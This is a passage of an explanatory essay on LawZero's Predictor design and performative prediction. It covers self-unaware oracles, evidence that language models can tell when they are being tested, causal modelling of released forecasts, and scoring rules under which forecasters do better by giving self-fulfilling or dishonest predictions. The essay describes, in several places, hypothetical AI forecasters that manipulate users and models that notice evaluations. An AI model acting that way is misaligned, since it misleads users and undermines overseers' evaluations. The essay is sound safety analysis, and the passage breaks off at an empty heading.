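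The trouble begins with the next question, because by then the system has read newspaper stories about the machine in Mexico that cured cancer. Asked about Alzheimer's disease, it may describe a scenario in which scientists in Mexico get the cure from their oracle, and it then has to predict what that oracle would tell them. Byrnes thinks the system is very unlikely to imagine a manipulative oracle, but out of caution he would ask for a cure invented by a group with no access to any AI oracle. That question is counterfactual, so leaving out the "me" doesn't entirely replace counterfactual questions.

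In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), John Maxwell suggests machine learning may produce this kind of ignorance by default. The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary prediction machine from a story by Abram Demski. Maxwell expects it to learn about itself the way neuroscientists learn about their own brains, by studying an object from the outside. He thinks the machine would need special code to single itself out in its world model.

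Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments. He argued that a network that models itself contains the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of that machinery. Training tends to favour simple networks, so he expects it to merge the two copies, which would produce a self-model in the full sense. Maxwell replied that a network does not automatically have information about its own workings, and compared the argument to claiming that a compression program should be especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that a modern network learns nearly all of its prediction machinery, so the duplicated information is there to merge. Neither had an experiment to settle the disagreement.

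Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that part of the disagreement was about training. If the network learns only from fixed records, its predictions can't change the data used to score them, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably look at itself from the outside. If it instead predicts the future and is scored on what then happens, training favours networks that account for their own influence. LawZero trains its Predictor on a fixed dataset, which is the safer case. But later datasets can include records of earlier Predictors and their effects, so even a Predictor with no "me" may learn a lot about machines very like itself.

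A system with no "me" in its world model can still give harmful answers. A commenter, Bunthut, imagined a system that holds the third-person belief that "the metal box on your desk" makes self-fulfilling predictions that lead people to use more paperclips. Asked whether the user's digital records will survive for a century, the system works out that this depends on the box's answer. It predicts that the box will give the lowest estimate that would come true, because people who distrust digital records buy more paper. It then gives that estimate as its own answer, which makes its belief about the box correct. It has manipulated the user without identifying itself with the box. Byrnes considers such a belief a bizarrely specific error that is unlikely to arise, which seems fair, but the example shows that safety depends on what the system believes about the machine as well as on whether it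 has a "me".

### Whether a capable model would find itself in its data

The main objection to Byrnes came from a commenter who agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but thought nobody knew how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better if it accounts for its own effects, so training for accuracy pushes the system towards modelling itself. The commenter also saw no way to tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware.

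Byrnes, who called the post brainstorming, withdrew a claim that every fixed computation without further inputs is self-unaware, and admitted that one of his main examples was less clear than he had thought. But he still distinguished between what a system does internally, such as writing a 0 to a certain register, and what happens in the world as a result. A system needs to know both to learn about its own influence. Removing all traces of the results from the data is very hard. A commenter who had worked in advertising recalled that a company had removed personal details from customer data to the legal standard, and its staff could still narrow any record down to three people. Byrnes would instead design the hardware and software so that the world model never receives the internal knowledge. That is a more tractable engineering problem, but it doesn't stop a system from working out from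 public information which machine it probably is.

Language models have since provided some evidence. *Situational awareness* is the usual term for a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2024 test in which Claude 3 Opus, asked about its situation, correctly inferred that it was part of a study of AI self-awareness, although the prompt didn't say so. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), models trained to make risky decisions or write insecure code could describe these habits without being trained to. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, from a model recognising that it is an AI to predicting its own behaviour. Citing tests from 2024, it reports that leading models have a firm grasp of the lowest level and an emerging ability at the next, which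 is distinguishing between contexts such as testing and real use.

Newer evidence on that second level is stronger. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the internal activity of six models, could separate test prompts from real-use prompts. It scored above 0.7 on all six, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they act on it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model said so often that it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

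Models do much worse at recognising their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell their own text from other models' text. They rarely did better than chance, and only four ever named themselves as the author. They tended to credit good writing to the GPT and Claude families, as an outside reader who knew only the models' reputations might. This fits Maxwell's picture of a system that sees itself from the outside. But a model can fail to recognise its own prose and still work out that it is an AI under test, and that knowledge is closer to what Byrnes needs to prevent.

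None of these experiments used a scientist AI. Companies train chatbots to speak as an AI assistant, which gives them a first-person identity to start from. LawZero's Predictor would learn from labelled records and wouldn't play a character, so it might be less inclined to think of itself in the first person. But its data would describe AI systems, data centres and LawZero's own plans, and its users would ask questions that only make sense if somebody is using such a system. The evidence makes it unwise to rely on a capable Predictor not working out that it is that system.

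### Telling the user which world the answer describes

A counterfactual answer does not mislead a user who knows which world it describes. "The chance that this bank fails is 3% if nobody sees this forecast" can be true whatever depositors do after reading it. If the scaffold drops the condition and publishes "3%", readers will take it as the bank's actual chance of failing, and it may be wrong even though the Predictor made no mistake. An investor who read Armstrong and O'Rourke's forecast of 6 without its condition would be wrong by 1.8.

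The user also needs to know how far the imagined world is from the actual one. Removing the whole system changes more than deleting a single forecast, which changes little. Hudson and Treutlein point out that people in a world without the system would want to build a replacement. Ruling that out means imagining a world where nobody can build an oracle, and it's unclear what counts as an oracle, since ordinary trading programs also make predictions that move markets. Hudson and Treutlein think a world without AI might still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. One of their suggestions is to replace the oracle with a simpler one that always gives a fixed set of probabilities, which keeps the imagined world closer to ours.

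The scaffold could also query the Predictor for two probabilities: that the bank fails if nobody sees the forecast, and that it fails if the forecast goes out. The user could compare them to see how much the answer depends on whether the forecast is seen. The Predictor needs accurate beliefs about its readers to estimate the second probability. If it were certain that nobody ever read its answers, it would give the same value for both.

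## Putting the system's answers inside its own model

Most people who ask whether a bank will fail want to know how likely that is once the forecast is out. The counterfactual question instead asks how likely failure would be if nobody read the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this premise is false because anyone who asks the question already intends to read the answer. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design no longer assumes that the answer goes unread. It treats each released answer as an event, like a newspaper story or a rise in interest rates, whose effects the Predictor must forecast.

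### What the network computes and what users see

The trained Predictor, $Q$, always returns a number between 0 and 1, written in binary to a fixed precision. The released prediction, $\widetilde{Q}$, is either a number or the symbol noprediction, which means that the scaffold released nothing. Under the guarded policy, $\gamma_Q$, the scaffold releases $Q$'s number for every query unless the guardrail blocks it.

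Suppose $Q$ computes a 3% chance that the bank fails. The scaffold might release 3% or nothing, and a faulty scaffold might release 40%. Depositors react only to what they see, so the causal theories need a variable for the released output $\widetilde{Q}$ but not for $Q$.

### A name for every release

Giving each release its own variable leads to a circle. Any statement in the system's language is a possible question, any question could get a released answer, and any statement about that answer is another possible question. Bengio and colleagues get out of the circle by building the language in levels:

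- Level 0 holds ordinary statements, such as "the bank fails in March".
- Level 1 adds statements about the numbers released for level-0 questions, one statement per binary digit. An example is "the first binary digit of the released probability that the bank fails in March is 1", which is true if the release is at least 50%.
- Level 2 adds statements about the numbers released for level-1 questions, and so on without end.

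In symbols,

$$\mathcal{S}_{k+1} = \mathcal{S}_k \cup \{\, \widetilde{Q}_n(y \mid x).b \;:\; x, y \in \mathcal{L}_k \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of statements at level $k$, $\mathcal{L}_k$ is everything you can build from them with "and" and "not", and $b$ picks out a digit. The subscript $n$ is the number of records in the Predictor's training data. The name of a release always sits one level above the question it answers, so the definitions never loop, although a fact about the world can still depend on the number released about it.

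The subscript distinguishes a forecast by last year's Predictor from one by this year's, which was trained on a larger dataset, so the two are different variables. The variable's name doesn't include who asked, when they asked or how many people read the answer. A 40% forecast that one analyst reads in private has the same name as a 40% forecast on the evening news, so the causal theories have to represent the audience separately.

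### What a release can change

The next step sorts all the variables into past and future. The past contains the records in the dataset and anything that could have caused one of them under some causal theory. Everything else is future, and this run's releases always count as future. The bank's bad loans from last year are in the past even if nobody observed them, because they could have affected the audited accounts in the dataset. Next week's withdrawals are in the future.

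A causal theory gives each variable an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and some random noise. Bengio and colleagues allow only theories in which this run's releases do not cause this run's training records, even indirectly. That matches the order of events, since LawZero would collect the records, train the Predictor on them and only then release anything. Without this restriction, a theory could explain a strange entry in last year's accounts as an effect of a forecast the system had not yet published.

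The ban applies only to the current run. If last year's Predictor published an alarming forecast and set off a bank run, this year's dataset can include both, and a theory can include the forecast as a cause of the bank run. If its theories assumed that nobody read its answers, the Predictor would have to attribute the bank run to something else, such as bad loans.

Bengio and colleagues briefly add that, in practice, they would also rule out theories in which a later event causes an earlier one. The split between past and future depends on this rule, because the past includes anything that could cause a record under *some* theory. Without the rule, next week's withdrawals would cause last year's accounts under some theory. The withdrawals would then count as past, and the design doesn't let a release affect the past.

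### Training on imagined releases

The Predictor then has to learn to answer queries of the form

$$Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(a \mid b) = q))$$

This is the probability of $y$ in context $x$ if the system releases $q$ as its answer to whether $a$ is true given $b$. The two questions can differ, so you could ask how likely a property developer is to default if the system releases 40% for the bank. In Fornasiere and colleagues' plainer description of the training, the questioner grants that the system may actually give a different answer, asks how likely an event would be if it gave $q$, and repeats this for different values of $q$.

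Suppose depositors ignore any forecast below 10% and panic at anything higher. The correct chance of failure might then be 3% if the scaffold releases a forecast of 3% or no forecast, and 45% if it releases a forecast of 40%. The estimate of last year's loans should be the same in every case, because the forecast can't change past loans.

The same requirement forbids any learning signal from flowing back through $\widetilde{Q}$ into $Q$. During training, the system may work through a chain in which it releases an answer of 40%, depositors panic and the bank fails. If errors in predicting the later events could adjust the 40%, the network might learn to give answers that make the future easier to predict. Heitzig traces this precaution to 2021 work by Ortega and colleagues, who wanted to stop a model from treating its own outputs as evidence about the world.

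Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to do this, which is to split the training objective in two:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}}; \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}}))$$

The first term fits the network's beliefs about the past to the records $D_n$. The second predicts the future from those beliefs. The stop-gradient operation, sg, passes numbers forward but blocks corrections from going back. Training can therefore revise the network's estimate of how depositors will react, but it can't push the network towards believing the loans were bad just to make a predicted failure fit better. Bengio and colleagues say this is enough to keep the effects of releases out of the training signal in the informal sense, but they haven't yet analysed whether it meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

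The mathematics also has a gap. Expressions with do(·) don't belong to the language built in levels, so these queries are not strictly part of the model. The proposed repair uses established tools, but I don't know how much of the construction it would change, so I would treat the mathematics as unfinished.

Fornasiere and colleagues say it is harder to make sure that the answers to these "what if you released $q$" questions are accurate, and they call this problem open.

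### The number is inside, the computation mostly isn't

The model now contains the released number and its consequences, but it needn't contain much about what produced the number. The language has no special names for the network's weights, the chips or the scaffold's code, though ordinary level-0 statements can describe them. Each causal theory must have an equation for every released digit, as it does for every other variable. But do(·) overrides that equation, and the requirements don't force it to resemble the real network.

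For questions that contain a do(·), this omission usually does little harm. Heitzig notes that conditioning on a report and intervening on it give the same result if the report arrives from outside, and differ only when the predictor models the process that generates its own report. In the bank's case, the loans affect the records, which affect the network, which affects the release. So an ideal reasoner that has all the records learns nothing more about the loans from the release.

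It would learn something if a cause outside the records affected both the release and the bank. Suppose an engineer hears a rumour that the bank is in trouble and makes the scaffold hold back forecasts about the bank. The missing forecast is then evidence of trouble. A query with do($\widetilde{Q}$ = noprediction) ignores that evidence, which is correct if you want to know what holding back the forecast would itself cause.

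### What a plain question assumes

Users won't write do(·) in their questions. They will ask how likely the bank is to fail in March, and the ideal answer to that plain question has to average over everything the system might release:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = \sum_q P_n(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q} = q)) \; P_n(\widetilde{Q} = q \mid x)$$

Here $\widetilde{Q}$ is the release for this same question, and the formula assumes no hidden common cause like the engineer's rumour. The first factor is the effect of each release, which the training on imagined releases is supposed to teach. The second is a belief about what the system will do, and the requirements don't specify where that belief should come from. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the posterior gives a single, well-defined answer once the prior, the data and the query are fixed, but the prior includes beliefs about releases, and different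 beliefs lead to different answers.

In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right is whatever number the system releases for it, kept between 25% and 75%, so any release in that range comes true. They assume that all releases are equally likely. The average over all releases is then 50% by symmetry, and if the system releases 50%, that comes true as well. The example needs left and right to be exact mirror images, which the uniform belief ensures. They acknowledge in a footnote that the conclusion depends on this belief, which nobody proposes for a real system.

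The bank has no such symmetry. If the Predictor considers every number from 0% to 100% equally likely to be released, it gives a 10% chance to a release that depositors ignore and a 90% chance to one that makes them panic:

$$0.10 \times 0.03 + 0.90 \times 0.45 = 0.408$$

The plain answer is about 41%, even though the bank has only a 3% chance of failing if the system releases 3% or stays silent. If the scaffold published the 41%, depositors would panic and the chance of failure would rise to 45%. A well-set guardrail would withhold the 41% if the named harms included bank failures. The user would then get no answer, although 3% would have been safe and correct.

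The formal definitions leave it unclear whether the scaffold would propose the 41%. Bengio and colleagues define the added risk of a release using a number that stays roughly correct after its own release. Their definition of the guarded policy, which their safety theorem is about, instead uses the plain answer $Q(y \mid x)$. The two numbers agree if the Predictor is right about what the system will release, but in the bank example they could differ by 38 percentage points.

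An accurate belief about releases would have to account for both the scaffold's rule and what $Q$ will compute. But training pushes $Q$ toward the posterior's answer to the question, and that answer depends on that belief about releases.

In the same footnote's example, the prior could settle the answer by assigning probability 1 to the system releasing one particular self-consistent number. If that number is 3%, the Predictor answers 3% and is right, and if it is 45%, the Predictor answers 45% and is also right, because publishing 45% causes a panic. Whoever writes the prior would be deciding whether the bank has a 3% or a 45% chance of failing, and the resulting posterior would still count as consequence-invariant.

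The Predictor could instead learn from the records of earlier releases. If 95 of 100 past forecasts for similar banks were below 10%, the plain answer falls to 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 45%, or about 5%. That is close to the truth, and depositors would ignore it. But if the first Predictor began with the uniform belief and the scaffold published its answers, the records would fill with alarming forecasts. The next Predictor would expect more of them, and its plain answer would approach 45%. Its forecasts would be well calibrated, but they would also be causing bank failures.

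The best remedy is for the scaffold to add a do(·) to every question before passing it to the Predictor. This removes the guesswork about the release in question, but the answer still averages over what the system will publish in reply to other queries, such as ones about the bank's creditors and rivals.

To fix all the releases at once, the scaffold would have to intervene on the entire policy, written do($\widetilde{Q} = \gamma_Q$). Bengio and colleagues use this expression to define a dangerous Predictor, but they apply it to the ideal posterior. The training requirement covers only single releases. Because $Q$ accepts only queries of limited length, a query couldn't list the policy's answers one by one. It could describe the policy's rule instead, but the Predictor would then have to predict its own outputs to work out what the rule releases.

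### Learning the effect of a release that has never happened

The first factor in the average, the effect of each release, is also hard to learn, because no bank's depositors have ever read a forecast from a scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues rely on a requirement that every future variable share its causal mechanism with some past variable:

$$f_y = f_{y'} \quad \text{for some past } y'$$

This formalises the assumption that causal laws don't change over time. Physics is an easy case for that assumption. In the bank example, next month's response to a published forecast might work through the same mechanism as the response to a credit-rating downgrade ten years ago.

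The requirement guarantees that a past partner exists but doesn't identify it. Depositors might treat a published 40% chance of failure like a rating agency's downgrade, or like a newspaper column that few people believe. Suppose the Predictor gives 60% weight to the first theory, which implies a 45% chance of failure, and 40% to the second, which implies 4%. Its answer is then about 29%, which fairly reflects its uncertainty but matches neither theory.

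Releases are future variables, so they need past partners too. From the second run onward, the releases of earlier Predictors can serve as these partners. The first run would need a substitute, such as the output of another forecasting program.

Ordinary records may not be enough to determine what effect releasing an answer has. Rating agencies, for example, tend to downgrade banks that are already in trouble. Suppose that 60 of 100 downgraded banks later failed. The agencies may be good at spotting weak banks and the downgrades may have had no effect, or the downgrades may have started bank runs. If both theories predict the same records, more records of the same kind will never change their relative weights. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states in its background section that, in general, observational data alone don't usually determine the effects of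 interventions. Heitzig lists a version of this problem as an open question for systems that predict their own influence, since outcomes can be observed only for the reports a system actually makes.

Accidents can help, as when a newspaper prints a warning about the wrong bank, but experiments are more dependable. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating "toy opportunities for performative prediction" and adding the results to the dataset, though they don't describe one. Researchers could give a few hundred volunteers small deposits in a pretend bank, show each group a randomly chosen failure forecast, and record who withdraws. Random forecasts carry no information about the bank's health, so any difference between the groups is an effect of the forecast. Because of the ban on releases that cause their own training data, the forecasts would have to come from an earlier Predictor or a random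 number generator, not from the Predictor in training. That Predictor would still learn how its own forecasts affect people, because the mechanisms are shared.

It is uncertain how far results from an experiment with volunteers would apply to a real bank run. The philosopher James Woodward, quoted in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), says that a causal generalisation may hold under some interventions and fail under others. Volunteers with $20 at stake may show how people read a percentage, but in a real run people also withdraw because they see others withdrawing.

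Depositors also change as they get used to the forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues connect performative prediction to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns estimated under one policy can fail under another because people adapt. Depositors who have seen ten accurate forecasts won't treat the eleventh like the first. A theory of how people come to trust a source might still hold for all eleven forecasts. The shared-mechanism requirement is most believable for theories this fundamental.

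Simulation is a weaker substitute for experiments. Developers can generate practice questions with do(·) from sampled pieces of the causal theories, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that simulated data would help with rare, high-risk situations. This practice teaches the network what its theories imply, but it can't show whether they are true. If all the leading theories underestimate how easily depositors panic, simulated bank runs will contain the same error, no matter how many are run.

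For low-stakes questions, the scaffold could experiment with real releases, for example by publishing some traffic forecasts and withholding others at random. Nobody could responsibly do this with failure forecasts for real banks, so the evidence will be thinnest for the releases that could do the most damage. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes one-off honest mistakes from the safety case. A wrong theory of how depositors behave would also be an honest mistake, but it would affect the forecasts for every bank. The safety theorem wouldn't protect against it, because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities, which would contain the same error.

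## Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose the Predictor has correctly learned what every possible release would do. The scaffold still has to pick a number to publish, and the natural rule is to pick one that is still right after people have read it. Bengio and colleagues write this rule as a consistency equation:

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q))$$

The right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of the chance of $y$ if the scaffold releases $q$. Any $q$ that solves the equation is a fixed point. A question can have one fixed point, several or none, depending on how people react.

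### A bank, a road and a reservoir

Write $f(q)$ for the chance of an event after the scaffold releases the forecast $q$.

Suppose a shakier bank than the one in the earlier examples has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 30%, and a 90% chance otherwise, because depositors panic. The scaffold would then be correct whether it published 10% or 90%.

Suppose drivers flock to a road if the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, which makes the actual chance 90%, and otherwise stay away, which makes it 10%. No forecast can be correct, because any number below 50% is too low and any number from 50% up is too high. Publishing exactly 50% gives the smallest possible error, 40 percentage points. Publishing 49% gives an error of 41 points, which is hardly worse, but raises the chance of a jam from 10% to 90%. The scaffold could pick between 49% and 50% at random with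 equal probability, which would make the overall chance of a jam about 50%. Reflective oracles avoid contradictions by randomizing in a similar way. But drivers would see only the number that was picked, and it would still be off by at least 40 percentage points.

Finally, take a town whose reservoir may run dry this summer. People save more water when the forecast is more alarming, so suppose that publishing a forecast of $q$ makes the true chance of running dry $f(q) = 0.8 - 0.6q$. Setting $q = 0.8 - 0.6q$ gives $1.6q = 0.8$, so 50% is the only correct forecast. A forecaster could find it by repeatedly replacing the published number with the true chance it produces. Starting from 80%, this gives 32%, then 61%, 44% and 54%. Each correction removes 40% of the remaining distance to 50%.

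### When a correct public forecast exists

After the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, social scientists debated whether anyone could publish a correct forecast about people who would read it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued that this was possible in principle for the price of a commodity. Herbert Simon argued the same for election polls that year. Palacio-Vera (2023) restates the argument in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If $P$ is the published prediction and $p = R(P)$ is the outcome after people react to it, a correct public prediction is a $P^*$ with $R(P^*) = P^*$. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a prediction exists if $R$ is continuous and its values stay within bounds.

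For a single probability, you can see why from a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, and any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet it. The road's curve misses the diagonal because it jumps from 0.9 to 0.1 at the critical point. The bank's curve also jumps but still meets the diagonal twice, so continuity guarantees a correct forecast but isn't necessary for one.

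Real drivers don't all change their minds at the same forecast, so the chance of a jam probably falls steeply as the forecast rises, rather than dropping all at once. Suppose it falls steadily from 90% at a forecast of 45% to 10% at a forecast of 55%. Then a forecast of 50% is correct after all. But each extra point in the forecast lowers the chance of a jam by eight points, so a forecaster who publishes 51% will be wrong by nine points.

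This makes the 1954 result less useful than it sounds. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is making a correct private forecast, but their forecaster has to know all of $R$, including how far people will believe what they read. Palacio-Vera points out that each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast, and that the forecaster may never discover which one applies. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the model to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

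Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe the public one. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist where no correct private one does. In that case the forecaster may have nothing to discover about the bank until somebody publishes a forecast.

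### What scoring rules reward

Most proposals for training a forecaster involve a score. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest beliefs. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The proof that proper rules reward honesty assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most later work also relies on it.

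In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning as performative prediction. They distinguished two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when you count its influence on the world. A performatively stable model has the lowest error in the world that its use has produced, so retraining it on fresh data changes nothing. The two can differ. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for probability forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable ones are exactly the fixed points.

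Two banks illustrate the difference. At each bank, every percentage point added to the forecast chance of failure raises the true chance by half a point. If the forecast is $q$ and the true chance is $f$, the expected Brier penalty is $f(1-q)^2 + (1-f)q^2$.

| Chance of failure | Honest forecast | Its penalty | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of failure after it | Its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
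| 0.2 + 0.5q | 40% | 0.24 | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 + 0.5q | 60% | 0.24 | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Each bank has only one fixed point, and in both cases the expert does better by lying, because the lie makes the outcome easier to predict and this outweighs the inaccuracy. The lie happens to help the stronger bank but pushes the weaker one towards collapse.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this in general. For any strictly proper rule and any probability other than 0% or 100%, they construct a world in which that probability is the only fixed point but another report scores better. Such worlds are not rare. If people's reactions follow a smooth curve drawn at random from a suitably broad distribution, the best-scoring report is almost surely not a fixed point, leaving aside reports of 0% or 100%. Moving the report slightly away from a fixed point barely reduces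 its accuracy, but it usually changes the event's probability, and the expert can choose the direction that makes the event easier to predict. The reservoir is an exception because its fixed point is 50%, where a small shift either way makes no difference to predictability.

On a yes-or-no question scored with the Brier score, if each extra point in the forecast moves the true chance by half a point, the forecast can be off by up to 25 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions, dropped 52 that took too long to solve, and measured the distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities. The average distance was 0.100, roughly equivalent to overstating one outcome by seven points and understating another by seven. The best-scoring report was farther from the fixed point,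 at 0.152 on average. These are toy worlds, so the results show only that such errors needn't be tiny.

Better scoring rules can help with yes-or-no questions. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that deters it within a model of such questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if forecasts have a limited effect on the event, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to honest. But the stakes then become extremely uneven. A human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no proper rule can get arbitrarily close to honest reporting when there are three or more outcomes.

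### Several honest answers, several futures

Even an expert who reports only fixed points may have several to choose from. In Abram Demski's 2019 story about the Predict-O-Matic, a start-up is building a machine to answer everybody's questions about the future. An intern points out that its answers will move share prices and votes, so it will often have to choose between several valid predictions, each leading to a different future. The founder suggests picking one at random. The intern replies that the fate of nations may depend on the choice, and wants to teach the machine human values. The founder thinks nobody would trust a machine with built-in values, and settles on the neutral-sounding rule of giving the answer with the lowest expected error.

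That rule favours predictable futures. For an honest forecast $q$, the expected Brier penalty is $q(1-q)$, which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For the shaky bank, 10% and 90% both have a penalty of 0.09, so the founder's rule scores a bank that probably survives the same as one that probably fails. If a panic made failure 95% likely instead of 90%, the alarming forecast would have a penalty of 0.0475 and the machine would publish it. Its record would then look excellent, because 95% of such banks would fail, as predicted.

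Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, among the fixed points for a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring one is always the lowest or the highest. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a bank run, and the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The AI would never choose 60%, even if the bank's customers would much prefer that to 90%.

Safety researchers worry about performative prediction even when the forecaster never says anything false. If a system answers questions for millions of people, and several answers to a question would each come true if given, whatever selects among them has a great deal of influence over what happens. Checking the forecasts against events won't reveal that influence, because whichever answer the system gives will turn out to be correct.

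Hudson and Treutlein, who also co-wrote the scoring-rule paper, call the oracle's behaviour here underspecified. Suppose a developer trains an oracle on old records that its forecasts couldn't have affected. One network would publish the lowest fixed point if people read its answers, another would publish the highest, and a third would ignore its readers. All three can fit the records equally well, so the developer can't tell from the training loss which one they have.

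An oracle might also reach a fixed point without comparing scores. It could start with a guess, compute what its world model implies given that forecast, take the result as its new forecast, and repeat until the two agree. For the shaky bank, a search that starts at 20% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 40% ends at 90%, so an arbitrary starting guess would determine whether the bank survives. Oesterheld and colleagues still think such a system would probably be safer, because it reports honestly and doesn't optimise the choice of fixed point for any goal.

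### LawZero's reply: the scaffold chooses in the open

LawZero takes the choice away from the network. The ideal posterior only has to give the chance of failure for each release the scaffold might make, and the scaffold solves the consistency equation. If forecasts are written to ten binary digits, for instance, there are 1,023 possible numbers. Ordinary code could query the Predictor about each one and list those that match the chance of failure predicted if they are released.

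Under Requirement 5.19, the scaffold must use explicit, audited criteria whenever it chooses among several consistent forecasts. Acceptable criteria, according to Bengio and colleagues, include the training objective, calibration on the existing dataset, fixed evaluation suites, the size of the mismatch in the consistency equation, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can publish one with roughly the smallest mismatch.

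Most of these criteria can't help choose between forecasts of 10% and 90% for the shaky bank. The training objective and the calibration figures describe the Predictor, which is the same whichever forecast is released. The mismatch is zero for both. Only the estimated harm differs, so in practice the scaffold would choose the future with less of whatever harm somebody had specified in advance. This is close to what the intern wanted, though LawZero would write the values in code that outsiders can inspect instead of training them into the network.

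In the road example, the smallest-mismatch rule picks a forecast of 50% over 49% because its error is lower by one hundredth, and that choice clears the road. An auditor could not tell this from the rule alone, but could from a log of the rejected forecasts that included the predicted result of each.

The search also gets harder when forecasts affect one another. If a run on one bank can start a run on a second, the scaffold has to find a pair of numbers that are correct together. If each number has ten binary digits, there are about a million pairs. For twenty connected banks, no computer could check every combination. The consistency equation covers one release at a time, and Bengio and colleagues don't specify how the scaffold should search for a consistent set.

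### Training that ignores which future happens

Audited code is little protection if the network has learned to bias its answers towards some outcome. The other half of LawZero's reply is consequence-invariance. Lu and Bengio explain in *AI SAFETY* (2026) that this means the Predictor's training score doesn't improve when its forecasts change the world.

A rule against rewarding consequences is hard to check, so Bengio and colleagues also give it a mathematical form based on symmetry. Suppose two futures are equally likely under the prior. If training ignores which of them happens, swapping them throughout the mathematics should leave training unchanged.

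They call such a swap a consequence shuffle, written $\sigma$. It is a reversible rearrangement of all possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For a fair coin tossed next week, one shuffle swaps each world where it lands heads with a matching world where it lands tails. Many shuffles exist because every causal theory contains random noise, and rearranging future noise does not change the prior.

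The definition has three parts, for a Predictor, a training objective $J$ and a training process $\nu$:

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x), \qquad J(Q) = J(\sigma Q), \qquad \nu(Q \to Q') = \nu(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

An invariant Predictor gives the same answer to a question and to its shuffled version. An invariant objective gives the same score to a Predictor and to its shuffled version. In an invariant training process, the probability $\nu(Q \to Q')$ that one step turns Predictor $Q$ into $Q'$ equals the probability that one step turns the shuffled version of $Q$ into the shuffled version of $Q'$. LawZero requires the objective and the training process to be invariant. It can't require the Predictor to be invariant throughout training, because a partly trained network makes errors that differ between a question and its shuffled version.

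The ideal posterior is invariant, and the proof takes one line:

$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y, \sigma x, D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x, D_n)} = \frac{P_0(y, x, D_n)}{P_0(x, D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x)$$

The middle step works because the shuffle preserves prior probabilities and doesn't move the records in $D_n$, since they belong to the past. Invariance alone doesn't make a Predictor good, since one that answers 50% to every question is also invariant.

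The definition rules out a preference between outcomes. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but releasing the first one's answers tends to make the coin land heads, and releasing the second one's tends to make it land tails. If the objective scores the first one better for that reason, it should score the second one better after a shuffle that swaps heads and tails. But an invariant objective gives both Predictors the same scores as before the shuffle, so it can't have had that preference.

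Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard for outsiders to test invariance from a system's behaviour. The coin argument covers a standard kind of violation, but they leave the exact relationship between the formal definition and the plain rule to future work.

### Steering a marker along a line

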